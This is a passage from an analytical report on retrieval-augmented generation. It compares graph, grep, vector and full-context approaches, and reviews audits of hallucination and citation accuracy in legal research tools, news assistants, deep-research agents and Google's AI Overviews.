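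The graph's lead also depends on the size of the model. Averaged over four test sets, the lead fell from 14.7 to 9.8 points when the trained agents went from 3 to 7 billion parameters. With Search-o1, it fell only from 7.8 to 7.2 points when the model went from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and on MuSiQue it grew. Current models are far stronger than any of these. Chen and colleagues, who used a better model, found that adding a graph tool to an agent with text search didn't help.

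### How scoring changes the ranking

Fan and colleagues also report F1 scores, which reverse their result on Natural Questions. With one search, the best graph method's answers contained the reference answer 48.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for vanilla RAG, but vanilla RAG had the higher F1, 39.3 to 27.9.

F1 penalizes extra words and the containment score doesn't. The two scores differ most for GraphSearch. With vanilla RAG, 58.3% of its Natural Questions answers contained the reference, but its F1 was 8.7. A 44-word answer that includes a two-word reference gets the same F1, so the system was probably writing whole paragraphs. On HotpotQA, GraphSearch scores 20 points higher with the graph than with vanilla RAG on containment, but half a point lower on F1.

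The containment score can also hide factual errors. An answer stating that the founder of Kestrel Labs was born in "Oslo, Bergen or Tromsø" would count as right.

A correct answer also may not depend on what the model retrieved. In one example from Fan and colleagues, the question is whether the Laleli Mosque and the Esma Sultan Mansion in Istanbul are in the same neighborhood. In their transcript of Search-o1 with vanilla RAG, the model looks up the mosque, never looks up the mansion, and answers "No". The answer is correct, but the retrieved text doesn't support it.

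### Text search and vector search inside agents

An agent doesn't necessarily need embeddings. It can search with grep, which programmers have long used to find every line containing a given string or pattern, and which coding agents use constantly. Grep needs no index, but it finds nothing if the model guesses the wrong words, though an agent can then try others.

Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared grep with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories, such as what preferences a user had mentioned or how many days had passed between two events. They ran five models in their own agent software, Chronos, and in the command-line agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The software either put search results in the prompt or saved them to a file for the model to open. The table gives accuracy for the three strongest models.

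| Model and software | Grep, in prompt | Grep, in file | Vector, in prompt | Vector, in file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1% | 80.2% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7% | 68.1% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 89.7% | 87.1% | 81.9% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 93.1% | 55.2% | 75.9% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chronos | 91.4% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 76.7% |
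| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 81.9% | 81.0% | 75.0% | 82.8% |

Grep beat vector search in all ten pairings of model and software when the results were placed in the prompt, but vector search won in five when the results were saved to a file. The software mattered as much as the search method. The same Claude model scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 in Codex lost 38 points when it had to open a file to read its grep results, presumably because it handled the extra step badly.

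But these figures don't replicate well within the paper. A second experiment varied how much irrelevant chat history surrounded the answer, and its largest setting should match the first experiment. In that setting, vector search won in five of the nine pairings that had results for both methods. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep in Claude Code scored 76.7% in the first experiment and 94.0% in this setting. With 116 questions, that is a difference of 20 answers, so a lead of a few points in the table isn't reliable evidence that one method is better.

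The grep condition in Chronos wasn't purely grep either, because that software starts every question with 15 results from vector search. The questions also favor grep, since many answers are exact dates, counts or phrases. Sen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that grep is better in general. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) makes a similar case for keyword search, based on tests that gave Claude 3 Sonnet command-line search tools. The vector-search baseline was weak, retrieving at most five passages of 300 tokens.

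A company with a small set of text files could reasonably try an agent that searches with grep before paying for a vector index, let alone a graph. Embeddings should still help with material in which people describe the same thing in different words, such as customer complaints.

### Reading the whole collection

Context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, have grown much larger. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) notes that Gemini 1.5 could already process 2 million tokens in 2024. That is enough to hold all the podcast transcripts in Edge and colleagues' test, but Wikipedia is about 1,400 times larger than that window. With large collections, a system therefore still has to retrieve text, and the choice is how much.

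When the whole corpus fits in the prompt, having the model read all of it often gives better answers than retrieval. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) cites comparisons in which long prompts were generally more accurate than RAG but cost much more. A prompt with a 200,000-token collection is 40 times as long as one with 5,000 tokens of retrieved passages, and the user pays for the full prompt with every question unless the provider can reuse earlier processing.

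Whether reading the full text works better than retrieval depends on the model and the type of document. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) describes tests of 11 models. Strong models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, did better with the full text, while weaker ones relied more on retrieval. The full text worked better for reports and academic papers, but retrieval was better value for novels. Most benchmarks stop at 128,000 tokens, so there is less evidence about the longer prompts that current models accept.

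Training can also make a model better at reading long texts. *LongR* (2026) trained a model to consult the evidence in its prompt as it reasons, and reports higher accuracy than vanilla and agentic RAG on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents. The paper suggests that retrieved passages often lack the surrounding context needed to connect them. The method's developers ran this comparison themselves, and one of the vanilla RAG systems they beat used an 8-billion-parameter model and scored only 34.6%.

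A compromise is to read in stages. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* ranks pages by retrieval score and gives the model one batch at a time. If the batch contains enough information, the model answers; otherwise, it gets the next batch. On average, this used less than half as many tokens as supplying everything at once. It should work well for single facts, but a model that reads A in one batch and B in another has to retain Finch's name between batches.

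More text can also explain gains that developers credit to a system's design. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* cites one comparison in which a well-tuned single search matched elaborate multi-stage systems when all could use the same number of tokens. Something similar happened to local search's lead when Han and colleagues gave vanilla RAG extra passages.

### Unsupported claims in research reports

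Research agents, which companies usually sell as "deep research", extend the search loop to dozens of web pages and write a long report with citations. Several agents often share the work. One summarizes search results, another turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report from the notes.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined reports on 20 topics from each of three leading open-source systems. They measured citation recall, here the share of sentences needing a citation that were supported by their cited sources, and traced each failure to the agent that introduced it. Some failures were hallucinations, meaning that nothing the agent had received supported the statement. The rest were citation mistakes, where support existed but the citation was missing or incomplete.

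| System | Citation recall | Share of errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

About 8% of MS-Agent's sentences seem to have contained hallucinations, against 13% of AI-Q's, even though MS-Agent had much lower citation recall. These figures come from multiplying the failure rate by the last column, and are rough because a sentence can contain more than one error. Many of MS-Agent's failures were clerical, and some of its citations pointed to its own internal notes instead of the source.

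TrajectoryKit was much worse, at nearly 90% by the same calculation. Its orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and attributed it to a real source. The whole system runs on a small open model, and Hirsch and colleagues think this explains the difference, although they didn't test the same system with a stronger model.

Combining documents was riskier than summarizing one. In AI-Q, 3.8% of snippets taken from a single page had problems, compared with 62.0% of sentences in summaries of several pages and 70.8% of those in the researcher's notes. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had an error rate of 0.9%, even though a very small model, GPT-5 nano, wrote them. These results are somewhat reassuring about condensing pages one at a time, but worrying for designs that summarize summaries.

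Two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to improve its citation recall. Replacing the researcher's notes with snippets from the original pages raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 topics, and telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. The standard errors are around 4 points, so the true gains could be much smaller or larger. GPT-5 mini was the judge, and its verdicts matched human ones for 76% of 50 sentences.

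Sometimes the cited page doesn't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten commercial systems from 2024 and 2025 cited. They counted an address as hallucinated if it didn't work and the Internet Archive had no record of it. By this measure, 3–13% of addresses were hallucinated, though a few may have belonged to real pages that the archive never saved.

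The rate of made-up links was 10.7% for the two research agents and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. The agents' rates differed too much for this to show that longer research causes made-up links. Google's agent had a rate of 13.3% and supplied most of the two agents' links, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the ordinary search models.

This error is easy to fix because software can test whether a link works. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that does this and let them correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and from about 5–6% to under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 nano did worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. A working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim, so a person or another model has to read the page to check.

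## Audits of retrieval products in use

Lawyers, news readers and people searching the web already use products that answer from retrieved sources, and outside groups have audited several of these products. Auditors ask a finished product questions, as a customer would, and check the answers. Overall error rates range from 9% to 45%, largely because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as errors. The audits rarely show how much retrieval helped, since companies don't sell the same product without retrieval.

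### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, began selling RAG tools in late 2023. Both promoted retrieval as a remedy for made-up law, and in February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said it cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of the companies' tools. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research draw on cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, draws only on guidance written by the company's lawyers.

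The researchers asked each tool 202 questions, which they registered publicly in advance so they couldn't pick questions to suit the results. Most were about general law or about rules that vary by place and date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

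People read every answer and marked it as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. An accurate answer had to be correct and cite valid law for its key points. Refusals, irrelevant replies and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
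| Lexis+ AI | March–April | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | May | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | March–April | 19% | 62% | 17–19% |

Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because it seldom gave a complete answer. It hallucinated in about half of its complete answers, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for errors. If errors were equally common per word in both tools, that difference in length would raise a 21% error rate to about 31%. Length seems to explain some of the gap, but not all.

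Without retrieval, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to a chart in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). This suggests that retrieval helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which could have made it less likely to respond that it didn't know. The commercial tools also had their own prompts and checks.

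The rates don't apply to everyday legal work either, because Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions. They were testing the companies' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and they found that it hadn't.

### Why the legal answers were wrong

Some of the hallucinated answers came from real documents. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to a real case that describes *Casey* and that no court has overturned. The outdated passage about Vietnam's 63 provinces caused the same problem.

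In another answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the decision that struck it down. Westlaw's tool stated that the Supreme Court had established a rule in *Robers v. United States*, when the Court had held the opposite. A lawyer who checked only that these cases exist would have missed all three errors.

Magesh and colleagues inferred what caused the hallucinations by comparing each tool's answers with the documents it listed as retrieved. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Some answers had more than one cause.

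| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply (wrong court or place, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model misread or misapplied the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by the hallucination rates gives rough figures for all 202 questions. Poor search contributed to errors on about 8% of questions with Lexis+ AI and 7% with Westlaw. Misreading contributed to errors on about 5% with Lexis+ AI and 20% with Westlaw. Most of Westlaw's extra errors therefore seem to have arisen after the search, where a better index of any kind would have helped little.

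The labels are reasonably reliable. A fourth reader, who hadn't discussed the answers with the others, graded 48 of the answers and agreed on 85% (kappa 0.77). The causes are less certain, because outsiders couldn't see exactly which passages the model received.

### Vendor replies and later legal tests

LexisNexis welcomed the study in *Stanford study finds Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses*, which says that Lexis+ AI gives accurate answers at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. That ratio matches the study's figures for Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which the researchers tested a month later, is a closer competitor because it also searches cases and statutes. Lexis+ AI was accurate only about 1.5 times as often as that tool.

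LexisNexis also repeated its promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations and said the tool is meant to assist lawyers rather than replace them. The promise holds only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would meet the same standard.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution because the products have changed since 2024. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, and current models should misread a court's decision much less often. Choosing a source that is still good law could remain harder, because the text of a case doesn't change when a later court overrules it.

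A later test by the company Vals AI compared legal tools with lawyers. In its own summary of the results, *Ready for Primetime* (2025), vLex reports that its tool Vincent AI matched or beat the lawyers' accuracy on four of the five tasks it attempted. The test doesn't show how much Lexis+ AI or Westlaw has improved.

### Law students working with AI

Audits of a tool's answers leave out the person who checks them, so Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested people and tools together in a randomized trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Law students did six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work, such as a memo, a persuasive letter and a nondisclosure agreement. Each student did two without AI, two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024 (Law360, *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*).

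The 2025 version of the study reported these numbers of hallucinations in the finished work:

| Students worked with | Hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Vincent AI | 3 |
| No AI | 4 |
| o1-preview | 11 |

LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) gives the number of students as 127. If they all finished every assignment, there were 254 assignments in each row, so even 11 hallucinations would affect at most about 4% of them. (For the published version, Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 students.)

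vLex advertised the result as showing that its tool hallucinates less than people do, but that claim rests on a difference of one. The gap between the two AI tools is more convincing, though still not conclusive. If both were equally prone to hallucination, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. The published abstract is more careful, stating only that Vincent AI "avoids introducing more hallucinations".

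The trial doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the tools also differed in their models and in the ready-made prompts that Vincent AI supplies. It also doesn't measure how often either tool produced a false statement, because the students could correct mistakes before handing in their work. This makes the results more relevant to a law firm, which cares about what reaches the client, but hard to compare with the 17–33% in the Stanford audit.

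Fewer hallucinations did not mean better work overall. On the four assignments where the quality of the students' work improved, it rose by 8–15% with Vincent AI and by 10–28% with o1-preview. Only o1-preview deepened the legal analysis. LawNext also reports mixed evidence on whether either tool improved accuracy, except that o1-preview helped when the students analyzed a single document they had been given, a task that needs no search.

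vLex and OpenAI gave the students free access to their tools but did not fund the study.

### Errors that reach the courts

Court records show that lawyers also miss AI errors. In *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 case discussed by LLRX, a federal appeals court dealt with errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a Westlaw AI tool. The brief's author apparently used CoCounsel after August 2025, so the version was later than those in the Stanford study. The case shows that access to a legal database doesn't guarantee a reliable brief. However, the author could have introduced some of the errors, and there is no proof in *Farris* that CoCounsel invented a case.

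Many other cases exist, but most can't be tied to retrieval. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, report more than 1,000 court filings with made-up citations. A database that Clio cites listed over 1,700 court decisions involving AI hallucinations by July 2026.

Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. 1,700 bad filings would be 0.17% of a million but 8.5% of 20,000. The true number of bad filings is also higher than the count, since some errors go unnoticed. The counts can't be used to rank products either, because a tool with many users will turn up in more cases than an equally reliable one with few.

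The records probably also overrepresent invented cases. A judge can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking it up, but has to read a real case to find that a brief misdescribes it. Clio, which sells a legal RAG tool, acknowledges that retrieval shifts the risk from invented cases to misdescribed ones. Retrieval tools may therefore cause more errors than their share of the records suggests.

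### News assistants

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a much larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in May and June 2025 and evaluated 2,709 of them.

The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant to its source. The EBU's accompanying toolkit defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the reader. By that standard, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

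| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the overall figures a lot. Without it, about 34% of answers had a significant issue and 18% had a significant sourcing issue.

The 20% for accuracy is closer to the share of false answers than the 45% people often quote for it, though even the 20% includes altered quotations. A sourcing issue could mean that the cited page didn't support a claim, that the answer gave no source, or that it credited the wrong one. In one answer about Elon Musk, Gemini attributed claims to a Radio France program but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of them. It also presented the program, which was satire, as news.

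Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Most people don't ask for news that way, and the instruction may have led assistants to credit a broadcaster with material they found elsewhere. The journalists were also judging how other companies' products used their employers' work, which could have made them stricter.

Leaving sourcing aside, answers were worst for fast-moving or disputed stories. Significant issues affected 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll but only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Retrieval is supposed to help most with recent events, but early reports are often out of date within hours and may conflict.

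The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in an earlier BBC test. They might have avoided some of the errors by refusing more often.

In the BBC's own evaluations, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the earlier test to 37%. As of July 2026, the EBU was still citing the October 2025 results, so its figures don't cover the latest assistants.

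### Tests of chatbots in 2026

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran a smaller test in 2026. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. Abu-Fadel reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026) that every chatbot caught the falsehood.

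Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test in which chatbots mostly debunked false stories and did better than search engines. AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, possibly because a chatbot has more opportunity to compare sources, but the test wasn't designed to find the cause.

This encouraging result fits the Stanford finding that the legal tools were most accurate on questions with false premises. But 30 questions about well-known propaganda can't establish a general error rate, because a chatbot may find several articles debunking a famous false story and none correcting a mistake in a little-read document.

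For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. None repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive political questions, but some presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. These errors resemble the legal tools' errors with overruled cases and other inapplicable sources. They could also come from the models' memory, since a chatbot with web access doesn't necessarily search before every answer.

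### Correct answers with unsupportive links

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, show that the accuracy of answers and how well their sources support them can move in opposite directions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes tests that Oumi, an AI startup, ran for *The New York Times* using 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA. Oumi ran the tests in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

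The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. However, the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Combining the two gives this breakdown of all answers:

| Answer | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported by its links | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Google's answers became more accurate but harder to check. Gemini 3 may have learned more facts in training and so add correct details that the linked pages don't contain. It may also take facts from one page and link to another. In either case, readers often can't tell from the links whether an answer is correct.

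Google objected that the study has "serious holes". OpenAI found some errors in SimpleQA's reference answers with its ChatGPT agent, and the benchmark's questions are more obscure than most searches. The Decoder's estimate that a 9% error rate means millions of wrong answers per hour is therefore probably too high. The study also used a strict standard for support. beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes the *Times* as counting an answer as "ungrounded" if the linked sites didn't completely support it, so one unsupported side detail could be enough for an answer to be counted that way.

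The definitions matter a great deal when comparing these audits. The next table shows how three of them would classify the same faults.

| Fault | Legal tools | News assistants | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement | Hallucinated | Accuracy issue | Wrong |
| A true statement with no source | Incomplete | Sourcing issue | Correct but unsupported |
| A true statement credited to a source that doesn't contain it | Hallucinated | Sourcing issue | Correct but unsupported |

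If the Google test had counted every unsupported answer as a failure, its error rate in February would have been 60% instead of 9%. This standard would be stricter than that of the legal study, which checked citations only for an answer's key points.

Two other studies looked only at citations. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in 2025 and concluded that all of them were bad at citing news. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) sent 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, checked the cited pages with a program that detects AI-written text, and found such text in pages cited by each engine. Detectors make mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate. But if a model made up a fact on one of these pages, a search engine could repeat it with a citation that fully supports it.

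### Graphs in customer service and law

None of these audits compares graph retrieval with passage retrieval. The companies publish few details of how their products search, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a product uses a graph.

The best-known example of Graph RAG in a working product is LinkedIn's customer-service system, which Xu and colleagues described in 2024. It builds a knowledge graph from past support tickets, linking related tickets and preserving the structure of each one so that a problem stays attached to its solution. Vanilla RAG could separate the problem from the solution by cutting a ticket into passages.

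*Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering for E-Commerce Customer Support* (2025) cites large gains in retrieval accuracy and answer quality from work of this kind. Neither measure counts the false statements that customers received. Support tickets are also unusually well suited to a graph because software can use their fields and links directly, which leaves less for a language model to extract wrongly. The paper's own design searches a graph and the original support documents at the same time.

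A company could test whether a graph reduces errors in a live product by randomly assigning customers to graph or passage search, keeping the model and prompt the same, and having people check a sample of answers without knowing which search produced them. Faster replies or happier customers wouldn't be enough to show fewer errors, since a wrong answer that sounds confident can also close a support ticket quickly.

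Law is another field where a graph could plausibly help, because it can explicitly record which decisions cite, follow or overrule earlier ones. If Lexis+ AI had followed a link from *Casey* to the 2022 decision, it could have found that the old standard no longer applied. But having such data isn't enough. Westlaw's tool could already draw on KeyCite, the company's system for marking whether a case is still good law, yet inapplicable sources contributed to about a quarter of its hallucinated answers.
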